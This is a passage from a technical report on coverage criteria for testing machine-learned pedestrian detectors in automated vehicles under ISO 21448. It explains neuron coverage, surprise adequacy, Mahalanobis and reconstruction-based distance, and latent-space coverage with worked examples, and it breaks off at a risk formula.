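# Coverage criteria for testing machine-learned perception in safety-critical vehicles

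## What coverage means for learned perception, and what ISO 21448 asks

Cars that brake or drive by themselves depend on a perception module, software that identifies objects, lanes and free space from sensor data. In current vehicles, that module usually contains neural networks, which engineers train on recorded data instead of writing the rules by hand. Developers use coverage criteria to help decide whether they have tested the module thoroughly enough before the car goes on sale. Each criterion divides something into parts, such as lines of code or kinds of weather, and counts the parts that the tests have reached. One family of criteria uses the distance between a test input and the network's training data. Surprise coverage, for instance, divides a range of such distances into equal intervals and measures the share that contain at least one test input.

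### Coverage of code

Only very small programs can be tested on every possible input, so testers need a rule for judging when a set of tests is sufficient. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines such a rule, usually called a test adequacy criterion, as a measure of how far a set of tests meets a stated set of conditions. The two simplest criteria count parts of the program text. Statement coverage is the share of instructions that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes, such as the "yes" and "no" of an if-statement, that at least one test takes.

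Suppose a program has a single rule, that it brakes if an object is closer than 20 metres. A test with an object at 10 metres executes every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is only 50%, because the test doesn't cover the case where the program does not brake. A second test, with an object at 40 metres, raises branch coverage to 100%. Now suppose the limit should have been 30 metres. Both tests would still pass. A test with an object at 25 metres would expose the fault, but neither criterion requires one.

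Full coverage therefore does not show that a program is correct. But tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never execute, so low coverage is a good reason to keep testing. Researchers have long disputed how well coverage correlates with finding faults, as *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) notes, but industry uses it anyway because it is simple to measure and takes few resources. Some standards make it compulsory. The European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C, which *DeepGauge* (2018) cites, requires 100% statement coverage for software at two critical levels.

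Line coverage loses even this modest value when the code runs a neural network. That code is short and repetitive. It multiplies the input by stored weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome to the next layer. The same lines run for a picture of an empty road and a picture of a child in front of the car, with only the numbers differing. *DeepXplore* (2017) ran ten randomly picked inputs through each of its networks, and they executed 100% of the Python code every time. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one input activates above a threshold, never went above 34%, and it was 1.5% or less for the three networks that classify ImageNet photographs. High neuron coverage is harder to reach, but it may still have little to do with faults, so these results don't show that it is a good substitute.

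Researchers have proposed many substitutes since 2017. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the subject and describes their underlying assumption that tests are more likely to uncover errors when they explore more of a model's behaviour. It lists the correlation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. *ADEPT* (Burnham, 2026) combines a representative selection of the measures, including distance from the training data, in a single tool.

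### From a camera image to the brake

One example is a car with a camera behind the windscreen and a network that finds pedestrians. The camera delivers perhaps 30 images a second, each a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The network turns each image into a list of rectangular boxes, each with a label ("pedestrian") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes below a chosen score and links the rest from one image to the next, so that a pedestrian becomes a track with a position and a speed. A planning function then estimates whether and how soon the pedestrian's path and the car's will meet, and applies the brakes if the time left is too short.

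Two things can go wrong with the boxes. In a missed detection (or false negative), the perception module fails to report a pedestrian who is there, so the car may not brake. In a false positive, the module reports a pedestrian who isn't there, so the car may brake hard and the vehicle behind may run into it. Developers can trade one error for the other by changing the minimum confidence score for a box. A higher minimum makes false positives rarer and missed detections more common.

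To count either error, a tester also needs a rule for how closely a predicted box must match the true box around a person. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the network draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. The pedestrian counts as found if the tester requires an IoU of 0.5, but as missed if the tester requires 0.7.

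Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that missing an object in a single frame may cause a momentary lack of braking, which the car can correct by braking slightly harder afterwards, but a miss that persists as the car approaches can become impossible to correct. At 50 km/h, a car travels about half a metre between two images and about 14 metres in a second. An average over separate images does not distinguish thirty misses scattered over an hour of driving, which may be harmless, from thirty in a row, which may kill somebody.

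### The data behind the detector and the road ahead of it

The training images come from particular drives, in particular places and seasons. The training distribution is the distribution of inputs from which developers drew those images, meaning which scenes occur and how often. The operational distribution is the distribution of inputs the vehicle receives in use. If the recordings come mostly from dry suburban streets and the customer drives in a rainy city centre, the two distributions differ, and a low error rate on the first is weak evidence of a low error rate on the second.

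The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developer intends the function to work, for instance daytime driving without snow on roads with a speed limit of up to 60 km/h. It doesn't specify how often each condition occurs, so two cities within the same ODD can present the detector with very different mixtures of crowds, parked vans and low sun.

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that people describe an ODD in words such as "rain" or "cyclist", while the network receives pixels, and either can change in ways nobody planned for. As a camera ages, its images change even if the street does not. When electric scooters arrive, a detector trained on data without any will generally label their riders as pedestrians.

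They also observe that "risk" has two meanings. In machine learning it is an average error that usually weights every example equally. In safety engineering a typical measure is how often a situation arises (exposure) multiplied by how bad the harm would be (severity). A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand has the same average error whether the person it misses is far away on the pavement or a child directly in front of the bumper. Below, "risk" always has the second meaning.

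### What ISO 26262 leaves out

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has two main safety standards for the electronics of road vehicles. The older series, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions such as a broken wire, a flipped bit in memory, or a program that departs from its specification. It rests on the assumption that a function is safe if it works as intended.

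This is not enough for the pedestrian detector, which may overlook someone in low sun even though the camera is sound and the code works as its programmers intended. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers this case. The title phrase, usually shortened to SOTIF, means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazardous behaviour caused by functional insufficiencies. The standard's introduction lists failure to perceive the environment correctly and lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes, and adds that such factors are particularly relevant to machine learning.

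A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. The specification is insufficient if, for example, the developer chose a detection range too short for the speeds in the ODD. The performance is insufficient if the specified range is adequate but the detector finds too few of the pedestrians within it. Either insufficiency may have no effect for a long time, until a triggering condition in the driving scenario, such as low sun behind the pedestrian, activates it. The resulting missed detections lead to hazardous behaviour, such as the vehicle not braking, which creates a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. Harm follows only if somebody is in the car's path and neither that person nor the driver averts the collision.

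The terms are less well defined in the standards than this section suggests. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard and triggering condition depend on it. They suggest starting from harm and working backward to define the other terms, which is roughly how this report uses them.

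ISO 21448 is also a young document. Its first version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), came out on 9 January 2019 as a publicly available specification (ISO/PAS 21448), a type of document that ISO issues to meet urgent demand. ISO must turn such a specification into a standard within six years or withdraw it, as Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) note in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*. The full standard replaced it in June 2022, extending the scope to all levels of driving automation and adding a clause on the period after release. A second edition is being developed. The German standards body dates the start of the project to 14 October 2025 in DIN's *Road vehicles*, and on 3 July 2026 the revision of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the stage at which a committee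 begins to study a working draft. Developers therefore still work to the 2022 text.

ISO 21448 is voluntary, but regulators have given it some force. Putze and colleagues report that United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in the standard, and that a German ordinance on autonomous driving accepts compliance with it as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

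### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four numbered areas by whether the developer knows of the scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in clear daylight, and tests show that the detector finds her | Area 2: a pedestrian crosses in low sun, and tests show that the detector misses her |
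| **Unknown** | Area 4: a person carries a ladder across the road; nobody thought of testing this, and the detector would cope | Area 3: a person crosses in a bulky costume; nobody thought of testing this, and the detector would fail |

The developer tries to make hazardous behaviour in areas 2 and 3 acceptably unlikely. For area 2, the developer modifies the function, perhaps by adding a radar or restricting use when the sun is low. Area 3 is harder because nobody has noticed the weaknesses yet, so the developer has to search for them and argue from statistics that any the search has not found are rare enough.

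Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of each area in the usual four-area diagram represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. For example, area 3 might contain a thousand scenarios that each arise once in a billion hours of driving, so that together they arise once in a million hours. Area 2 might contain a single scenario, low sun at a crossing, that arises once in a thousand hours. If each occurrence is equally likely to end in an equally severe injury, the area 2 scenario poses a thousand times the combined risk of those in area 3. A developer who found and repaired 900 of the scenarios in area 3 would shrink it to a tenth of its size on the diagram but leave the total risk almost unchanged.

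### From tolerable harm to hours of testing

Under ISO 21448, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, the level of risk it has justified as tolerable. One possible justification is a positive risk balance, roughly meaning that the new system prevents more harm than it causes. The criterion may be qualitative, and Putze and colleagues remark that none of the clauses they examined on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy requires a number for the risk. A numerical criterion typically concerns events so rare that no practical test drive would show whether the car meets it. The developer therefore derives a validation target, an amount of testing or a test result that would support the claim that the car meets the criterion.

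An annex to the standard contains a pattern for this, which Putze and colleagues take apart. In simplified notation it reads

A = R × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where A is the tolerable rate of a given harm and R the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour that leads to it. The first probability, p₁, is the chance that the behaviour occurs in a scene where it can do harm, p₂ the chance that nobody then averts the accident, and p₃ the chance that the injury reaches the severity in question.

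As an invented example, let A be one serious injury in ten million hours, and let the behaviour be that the car overlooks a roadside pedestrian for more than a second. The pedestrian steps out in one case in a hundred (p₁ = 0.01), nobody reacts in time in half of those cases (p₂ = 0.5), and a fifth of the collisions cause serious injury (p₃ = 0.2). The product of these probabilities is one in a thousand, so the car may overlook a pedestrian this way at most once in 10,000 hours.

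If such lapses occur at random and at a constant rate R, the chance of seeing none in τ hours is e^(−Rτ). The developer wants that chance to be small in case the true rate is as high as R. Setting it to 1 − α, where α is the desired level of confidence, gives

τ = −ln(1 − α) / R

For 95% confidence, the validation target τ is about 30,000 hours of driving without a lapse. Testing the original criterion directly at the same confidence would take a thousand times as much driving.

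Putze and colleagues object that several hazardous behaviours generally contribute to one kind of harm, so their contributions have to be added up, and that the probabilities depend on the system itself, including the routes it tends to take. The 30,000 hours are also informative only if they resemble the operational distribution. The same number of hours on an empty motorway would meet the target but provide almost no evidence about pedestrians.

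Residual risk is the combined risk from known and unknown scenarios that remains after the developer has applied all its safety measures. If the evidence shows that this risk satisfies the acceptance criterion, the developer can release the function but must keep monitoring it in the field.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has to persuade a reader, usually an assessor or an authority. Its main claim might be that the braking function is acceptably safe on urban roads by day. Narrower claims support the main one, such as that the detector finds pedestrians reliably within the ODD, and test results, analyses and field data support the narrower claims. The assessor has to check both that the evidence is accurate and that it supports the claim above it. For example, a figure of 100% line coverage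 for a neural network can be accurate without supporting the claim that the network detects pedestrians reliably.

Distance from the training data may provide such evidence. Henriksson and colleagues regard driving in surroundings that differ too much from what the perception module learned as a major hazard in the sense of SOTIF, and many of the scenarios in area 3 may well involve such surroundings. Suppose a developer measures how far each test image lies from the training data, shows that the tests cover every interval of distance from the most familiar images to the strangest, and includes the result in the safety case. Unlike an hour of test driving, which has a known relation to risk under the assumptions above, an interval of distance has no such relation established, so it is unclear what this coverage shows about the remaining risk.

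## How distance from the training data is measured and turned into coverage

The meaning of covering an interval of distance depends on how the tester computed the distance. Researchers have proposed several formulas since 2018, and they do not always rank images in the same order. Most use the values a network computes internally while processing an image. Earlier criteria also used those values, but only to count neurons.

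### Counting neurons

A neuron is the smallest computing unit of a network. The number that neuron n computes for input x is its activation value, a(x, n). For a test set X and a network with a set N of neurons, neuron coverage at threshold h is

NC(X) = |{n in N : a(x, n) > h for at least one x in X}| / |N|

where the vertical bars give the number of members of a set.

*DeepGauge* introduced finer criteria, which use the training data to give each neuron a range of its own. The tester runs all the training images through the network and notes the lowest and highest value that each neuron takes. For k-multisection neuron coverage, the tester then cuts each neuron's range into k equal sections and computes the share of them that the tests reach:

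KMNC(X) = (sections that at least one x in X reaches, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Two more criteria deal with values outside the range. Let U be the set of neurons that at least one test drives above their highest training value, and L the set that at least one test drives below their lowest. Neuron boundary coverage counts both, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the first:

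NBC(X) = (|U| + |L|) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(X) = |U| / |N|

Suppose a network had a single neuron whose output ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data, and the tester divided that range into five equal sections. Three test images that produced outputs of 1, 7 and 14 would reach two of the five sections, so k-multisection coverage would be 40%. The output of 14 is above the range and none is below it, so boundary coverage would be 50% and strong activation coverage 100%. If the third image produced 140 instead of 14, all three percentages would stay the same.

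Coverage figures also depend heavily on the settings. In the *DeepGauge* experiments, 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered 70.4% of the sections of a small network called LeNet-4 when k, the number of sections per neuron, was 1,000, and 39.7% when k was 10,000. The same images gave a boundary coverage of 9.1%. Moving each boundary outward by one standard deviation of the neuron's training values reduced this to 0.3%.

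In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) objected that counting neurons discards how far an input lies from what the network learned, as with the 14 and the 140 above. They added that the counts reveal little about any one image. An image that keeps every neuron within its range scores exactly 1/k, however ordinary or odd it is. They argued that diversity matters mainly in relation to the training data, because a network is more likely to make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. They therefore proposed giving each input a number called surprise adequacy, shortened here to surprise.

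### The activation trace

To compute surprise, the tester first chooses an ordered list of m neurons, usually all those in one layer. The activation trace of an input x is the list of values that these neurons take when the network processes x:

α(x) = (a(x, 1), a(x, 2), …, a(x, m))

If the layer has three neurons and an image gives them the values 0.2, 0 and 1.7, the image's trace is (0.2, 0, 1.7), a point in three-dimensional space. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so the space has that many dimensions, but the geometry is the same. The tester runs every training image through the network once and stores the traces, which form a cloud of points. A new image's trace is another point, and the image's surprise is some measure of how far that point lies from the cloud.

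The tester can measure a new image's surprise without knowing what the image shows. This makes surprise attractive for road data, where labeling images costs much more than recording them. But because surprise is measured without labels, the tester can't use it alone to determine whether the network's answer was right.

### Surprise as rarity

The first of the two formulas in the 2018 paper gives an input a high surprise if few training traces lie near its own. It relies on kernel density estimation, a standard way of estimating how densely points fill a space. The method places a small bell-shaped hill on every training trace and averages the heights of all these hills at the point of interest:

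f(x) = (1 / |T|) × Σ K(α(x) − α(t)), summed over all t in T

Here T is the training set and K is the bell curve. Its width, called the bandwidth, is a setting. Where many training traces lie close together, their hills overlap and f(x) is high. Surprise should rise as density falls, so Kim, Feldt and Yoo take the negative logarithm and call the result likelihood-based surprise:

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

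Suppose a neuron takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on the three images in a training set, and the bandwidth is 1. A new image with the value 2 has a density of 0.29 and a surprise of 1.2, while one with the value 6 has a density of 0.0015 and a surprise of 6.5. Halving the bandwidth barely changes the surprise at 2, which becomes 1.1, but raises the surprise at 6 to 19.3, although the network and the images are the same. Likelihood-based surprise therefore has no natural scale, so a value of 10, for example, is not high or low in itself. It can also be negative, because a density can exceed 1.

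For a classifier, which puts each image into one of several classes, the method compares a new image only with the training images that the network puts in the same class. This is because an image that is unusual for a "pedestrian" may still lie close to many training images of other things. The method also leaves out neurons whose values hardly vary over the training set, since they add computing time but almost no information. Even so, it works only on a selection of neurons, because with all of them the calculation loses too much numerical precision to be usable.

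### Surprise as a ratio of distances

The second formula, distance-based surprise, uses ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance and takes three steps. The tester finds the training image x_a whose trace lies nearest to that of x, among those that the network puts in the same class as x, and measures the distance:

dist_a = ‖α(x) − α(x_a)‖

Next, the tester starts from x_a and finds the nearest trace that belongs to any other class. Call that image x_b:

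dist_b = ‖α(x_a) − α(x_b)‖

Distance-based surprise is the first distance divided by the second:

DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b

In an invented example, a network labels two test images "pedestrian". The first image's trace is 2 away from the nearest pedestrian in the training data, and that pedestrian is 8 away from the nearest training image of anything else, so the surprise is 2/8 = 0.25. For the second image, the distances are 6 and 5, so the surprise is 6/5 = 1.2. The second image is farther from its nearest pedestrian than that pedestrian is from an image of something else, such as a lamp post. Scaling all the traces by the same factor doesn't change the ratio, so values are easier to compare between networks than those of the likelihood-based form.

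These formulas use the class the network predicts, which may not be the true one. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, the tester measures the distance to the nearest lamp post in the training data. That distance may be small, so a dangerous error can get a low surprise score.

Distance-based surprise doesn't suit a network that predicts a steering angle, because the output is a number and there is no "other class" from which to take x_b. Kim, Feldt and Yoo point out that without class boundaries, a large distance from another training trace doesn't guarantee that an input is surprising, because its trace may still lie in a crowded part of the space. They therefore used only the likelihood-based form for steering. A tester could divide the angles into artificial classes, for instance one per degree, but two nearly identical bends at 2.9 and 3.1 degrees would then fall into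 different classes. The dist_b between them would be tiny, so an ordinary road could get a very high surprise score.

### Mahalanobis distance

Both formulas require the tester to compare each new trace with many stored ones, which soon becomes impractical for a carmaker. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) found this in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, a study with Hyundai. They tested a network that assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, lane marking or vehicle. Each image is 512 by 336 pixels and each pixel has its own trace, so the first training set of 16,549 images yields about 2.8 billion traces.

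They replaced the stored traces with a summary. For each class, the tester computes the mean trace μ and the covariance matrix S, which records how much each neuron's value varies and how the values vary together. The surprise of a new trace is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

MDSA(x) = √((α(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (α(x) − μ))

The tester computes μ and the inverse of S once. Each new trace then requires only a few matrix operations, regardless of the size of the training set.

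The difference from ordinary distance is that Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation for less in directions where the training data vary a lot. Take a layer with two neurons, whose training values have a mean of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 1, and no correlation. The formula then reduces to

√(d₁² / 4 + d₂² / 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are the deviations of the two neurons from their means. The point (4, 0) has a Euclidean distance of 4 from the mean, and the point (2, 2) only 2.83. In Mahalanobis distance the order reverses. The first point is at √(16/4) = 2, and the second at √(4/4 + 4/1) = √5, or about 2.24. A deviation of 4 in the first neuron is two standard deviations, which is unusual but not extreme. The second point is one standard deviation out in the first neuron and two in the second, so it fits the training data slightly less well.

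A mean and a covariance matrix describe a single cluster of traces well, but they can be misleading when there are several clusters. Suppose half the training images come from bright days and half from dark nights, and their traces form two separate clusters. The mean lies between them. An image taken at dusk whose trace fell exactly at the mean would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible surprise, although no training image resembles it. Kernel density estimation would give it a high surprise because no training traces are nearby.

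In the Hyundai study, Kim and colleagues (2020) also had to define a trace for images that contain many objects. The network computes its features on a coarse grid of 64 by 42 points and enlarges only the final classification to full size, so they enlarged the features too, which gave each pixel a trace to match its label. They grouped the training pixels by class because comparing a pixel with pixels of all classes would have produced very noisy values.

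The same problem is harder for a pedestrian detector because it reports boxes rather than a class for each pixel. If the tester takes one trace for the whole image, an unusual pedestrian on an ordinary street may hardly change the result. Taking one trace per predicted box gives no surprise value for a missed pedestrian, the case that matters most, because there is no box. The tester can take a trace at the pedestrian's true location, but somebody has to label the image first. At public prices in 2020, labelling one second of video for the Hyundai task would have cost roughly 300 to 600 dollars. Transformers, a type of network now common in vision, add a further choice because they typically divide an image into patches and compute a separate list of values for each patch in every layer.

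### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder measures distance from the training data without using the network under test. It consists of two networks in sequence. The encoder E compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the image from that list. Engineers train the pair on the same images as the perception module, so that the rebuilt image differs as little as possible from the original. The reconstruction error, given here in the notation of Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, is

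R(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖

If an image has four pixels with brightness 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the autoencoder rebuilds them as 12, 20, 29 and 38, the differences are 2, 0, 1 and 2. The error is √(4 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 3. The short list of numbers into which the autoencoder compresses an image has room only for patterns that are common in the training data, so the error should be larger for images that lack those patterns.

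Reconstruction error is computed without the perception module, so an image has the same error whether the car uses a good detector or a bad one. Surprise depends on both the network and the image. Dola and colleagues note that networks learn different features from identical camera images when one predicts collisions, another the steering angle and a third the presence of pedestrians. An image may therefore be unusual for one network and ordinary for another, which reconstruction error can't reflect. The error is also summed over all pixels, so a distant pedestrian who covers 50 of them contributes little, while wet leaves across half the image may contribute a great deal.

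### From surprise to coverage

Each of these formulas gives one number per image. With an upper limit L and n equal intervals between 0 and L, surprise coverage is

SC(X) = (number of intervals that contain the surprise of at least one x in X) / n

Kim, Feldt and Yoo need the upper limit on surprise because the measure has no maximum. A photograph of a traffic sign would have an extremely high surprise value for a network that classifies animals, but testing the network on it would serve no purpose.

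The two pedestrian images above have surprises of 0.25 and 1.2. With a limit of 2 and ten intervals, each interval is 0.2 wide. The first image falls into the second interval, from 0.2 to 0.4. The second falls into the sixth, from 1.0 to 1.2, which includes its upper end. Two of the ten intervals are filled, so coverage is 20%. With a limit of 1 and ten intervals, each interval is 0.1 wide. The first image still fills one, but the second is beyond the limit and is not counted, so coverage is 10%. With a limit of 2 and 1,000 intervals, the same two images give 0.2% coverage.

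Each image has only one surprise value and fills at most one interval, whereas a single test can execute most of the lines in a program. Full coverage of 1,000 intervals therefore requires at least 1,000 images. Once an interval contains an image, adding more images to it does not increase coverage. An image counts toward coverage whether or not the network handles it correctly, so testers have to report failures separately. Experiments are needed to determine whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults.

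Surprise coverage at least responds to changes that barely affect neuron coverage. Kim, Feldt and Yoo started with the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added five batches of 1,000 adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. Neuron coverage rose from 42.7% to 45.5%. Likelihood-based surprise coverage rose from 29.5% to 62.0%, and distance-based surprise coverage from 46.0% to 72.3%. For a steering network called Dave-2, adding images with black rectangles and altered lighting raised likelihood-based coverage from 30% to 76%. Images altered to this degree are much easier to tell from the training data than an unfamiliar street is, so the result is weak evidence about road tests.

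### Layer, limit and number of intervals

The 2018 paper set all three by hand for these experiments. It used 1,000 intervals throughout and the following settings for likelihood-based coverage. The last column gives the coverage reached by each network's ordinary test images.

| Network | Layer | Limit | Width of one interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier (MNIST) | last hidden layer | 2,000 | 2 | 29.5% |
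| Classifier of small photographs (CIFAR-10) | third of eight activation layers | 100 | 0.1 | 46.2% |
| Steering network Dave-2 | an early convolution layer | 150 | 0.15 | 30.0% |
| Steering network Chauffeur | a later convolution layer | 5 | 0.005 | 48.9% |

The highest limit is 400 times the lowest. Distance-based coverage was computed only for the two classifiers, with a limit of 2 for both. The table does not show that Chauffeur's test images were more varied than Dave-2's, because the two percentages refer to different ranges. A developer could also raise a low coverage figure without testing anything new. If all the test images have a surprise below half the limit, halving the limit while keeping the interval width unchanged doubles the coverage.

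For a safety case, the developer would therefore have to set the limit before seeing the results and justify it. A sensible justification would refer to the operational design domain. For instance, the limit could lie just above the highest surprise that engineers found among images from the roads, weather and times of day in which the function has to work. This requires a good collection of such images.

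The choice of layer matters just as much. To test how well surprise separates adversarial examples from ordinary images, Kim, Feldt and Yoo trained a simple classifier on the surprise values of 1,000 images of each kind and tested it on 9,000 more of each. They scored it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one. The AUC is 100% for a perfect measure and 50% for random guessing.

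On MNIST, likelihood-based surprise separated images altered by the Carlini and Wagner attack from ordinary ones with an AUC between 99.23% and 99.61% in three of the four layers. In the last hidden layer, the AUC was 37.96%, below the 50% expected by chance, because the attacked images tended to be less surprising there than the ordinary ones. Distance-based surprise had an AUC above 99% in all four layers. The coverage figures above also come from the last hidden layer, where adding 1,000 Carlini and Wagner images raised likelihood-based coverage only from 61.9% to 62.0%. However, those images were added last, when others had already filled many of the intervals, so the choice of layer may not fully explain the small increase.

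The best layer for measuring surprise depends on the attack, so a fixed rule such as "take the deepest layer" doesn't work. On CIFAR-10, likelihood-based surprise detected a one-step attack (FGSM) with an AUC of 93.3% in an early pooling layer and 59.3% in the deepest layer. For an attack that repeats many small steps (BIM-B), the AUC was 78.9% in the early layer and 99.6% in the deepest. A tester who tuned the layer on one attack would have chosen badly for the other. The same could well happen with glare and fog, and testers can't tune a layer on conditions that nobody has thought of.

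Hardware sometimes limits which layers can be used to measure distance. In *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) calculated distance-based surprise from only the last one or two layers because the earlier layers had too many neurons for their hardware, although they knew that middle layers might work better.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) proposed a criterion with no limit or intervals to set. It measures how widely the neurons' values spread over a test set, based on their variances and covariances. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) replied in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a coverage criterion should never fall when the tester adds tests, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum, so that the tester can tell when to stop. Spread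 meets none of these requirements. For example, if two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests.

Yuan and colleagues had suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the tests at +5 and −5 come first and are kept, but 100 if they come last and are ignored. In the reviewers' experiments, the order changed the result by up to 10.42%. Surprise coverage meets all three demands because an interval stays covered once it contains a test, and there are only n intervals. This depends on the intervals and the limit, so the tester can't simply remove them. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues leave open whether a continuous measure, perhaps one based on volume, could also meet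 the demands.

### Faster computation and unstable scores

Computing distance-based surprise for 10,000 test images against 60,000 training images can require hundreds of millions of distance calculations. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) presents a faster version of the original program that gives the same results. On a desktop computer, it cut the time for the MNIST test set from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 4 seconds.

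The researchers also tested whether all the training data is needed by comparing three ways of selecting part of it. The simplest is to draw images at random, which on average preserves the distribution of the traces. The second keeps the least surprising training images of each class to try to exclude mislabelled or highly unusual ones, because a test image close to one of those gets a misleadingly low surprise score. The third removes one of any two nearly identical traces in the same class, because the other gives almost the same distance. With a third of the training data, random selection and the removal of near-duplicates each reduced the ability of distance-based surprise to detect adversarial images by less than 1%, and keeping the least surprising images reduced it by less than 2%. Random selection did slightly better than the other two on images with more realistic damage, such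 as altered contrast. For likelihood-based surprise, the researchers considered only random selection suitable, and scores remained good with half the data.

*Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (2023), the journal version of the 2018 work, reports that sampling also makes the calculation feasible for ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs. It describes surprise as how far out-of-distribution an input is.

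Weiss and colleagues trained the same MNIST network 100 times. Training starts from random weights, so each run produces slightly different traces even if accuracy is much the same. For adversarial images, the AUC of likelihood-based surprise ranged from 88.2% to 96.3% across the 100 networks, a spread of 8.1 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for the distance-based form. Average AUC was lower for images with realistic damage than for adversarial images, at 77.9% versus 92.4% for the likelihood-based form and 83.5% versus 97.1% for the distance-based form. This is a reason to discount the near-perfect figures of 2018 when considering images from a dirty camera. The bandwidth of the kernel density estimate affected both the average and the spread, although standard rules for choosing it worked well.

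Weiss and colleagues recommend computing likelihood-based surprise on several independently trained networks and taking the mean. A car, however, drives with one particular network, which its developer will probably retrain for every major update. Retraining gives each test image a new trace and a new surprise, so coverage can rise or fall even when the test images stay the same. Weiss and colleagues measured detection scores on one small data set, not coverage, so the size of this effect for a pedestrian detector is unknown.

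### Coverage in a latent space

Surprise reduces everything unusual about an image to one number. A foggy picture and a picture from a tilted camera may have the same surprise, so twenty foggy pictures can cover as many intervals as ten foggy and ten tilted ones. Dola and colleagues separate several kinds of variation. They train a variational autoencoder, which represents each image as a short list of numbers. The numbers in each position approximately follow a standard normal distribution. The space of these lists is called the latent space, and each position is one of its dimensions. In favourable cases, a dimension corresponds to a recognisable property. For dSprites, a set of artificial black-and-white images of simple shapes, five dimensions turned out to represent horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape.

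The tester first removes images that a separate detector classifies as out-of-distribution, and encodes the rest. Dimensions that hardly vary from image to image carry no information, so the tester drops them. The tester also drops any encoded image that falls in an extremely improbable part of the latent space, then cuts each remaining dimension into intervals of equal probability. With four intervals, the cuts lie at about −0.67, 0 and 0.67. Coverage is the share of feasible combinations of t intervals, each from a different dimension, that occur in at least one test image.

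A worked example uses four dSprites images, including a completely black one that the detector rejects. Five useful dimensions with four intervals each give 20 intervals. The three remaining images could cover at most 15 of these and cover 11, so coverage for t = 1 is 55%. Unlike surprise coverage, this method can also help fill the gaps. In the example, decoding values from the nine missing intervals produced two new images that raised coverage to 100%.

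Higher values of t, the number of dimensions combined, make the criterion stricter. For pairs (t = 2), there are 10 ways to choose two of the five dimensions and 16 combinations of intervals for each pair, which makes 160 combinations before the tester removes infeasible ones. A single image covers 10 of them. Byun and Rayadurgam had earlier proposed counting combinations over all dimensions at once, which would mean around 10⁸¹ combinations for several of the data sets that Dola and colleagues studied.

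The largest difference from surprise coverage is that input distribution coverage never counts out-of-distribution images, whereas surprise coverage gives testers credit for images increasingly far from the training data, up to the limit. Excluding out-of-distribution images prevents testers from inflating the figure with random noise that no camera would produce. But if the out-of-distribution detector also rejects images of a pedestrian in a bulky costume, a test set can reach 100% coverage without any such images, and these may belong to the unknown hazardous scenarios that developers should look for under ISO 21448.

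The detector's threshold is also a choice. The threshold for dSprites was the one that best separated its shapes from handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, blank images and random noise, all of which are easy to distinguish from dSprites images. To set a threshold for road images, a developer would need examples of unusual but possible roads, and would have to decide which of them the car must be able to handle.

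## What theory says about distance and residual risk

Residual risk depends on what the car meets on the road, how often its perception fails there, and how badly people are hurt as a result. If a tester sorts all possible inputs into K kinds, the risk per input is

R = Σ wₖ × pₖ × sₖ, summed over k = 1, …, K

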